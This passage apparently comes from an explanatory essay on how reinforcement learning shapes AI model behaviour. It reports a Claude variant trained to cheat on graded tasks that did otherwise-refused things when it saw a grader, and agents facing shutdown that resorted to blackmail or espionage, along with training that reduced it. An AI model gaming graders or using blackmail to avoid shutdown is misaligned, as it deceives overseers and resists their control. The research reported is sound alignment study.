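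The effects of reinforcement learning don't always spread so widely. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated inventively on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that its response would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. The model seems to start seeking reward when a setting resembles its training, so a single utility function would describe the whole model badly.

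The character view also offers an answer to Russell's worry about self-preservation. If models learn from text how a threatened character behaves, other text might teach them to behave differently. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining the models' intended values before showing them examples of the desired behaviour. They then tested the models as agents that learn they are about to be shut down and could resort to blackmail or espionage. For Qwen3-32B, the average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7%. The researchers have not tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, the stage at which o3 became more sensitive to its grader.
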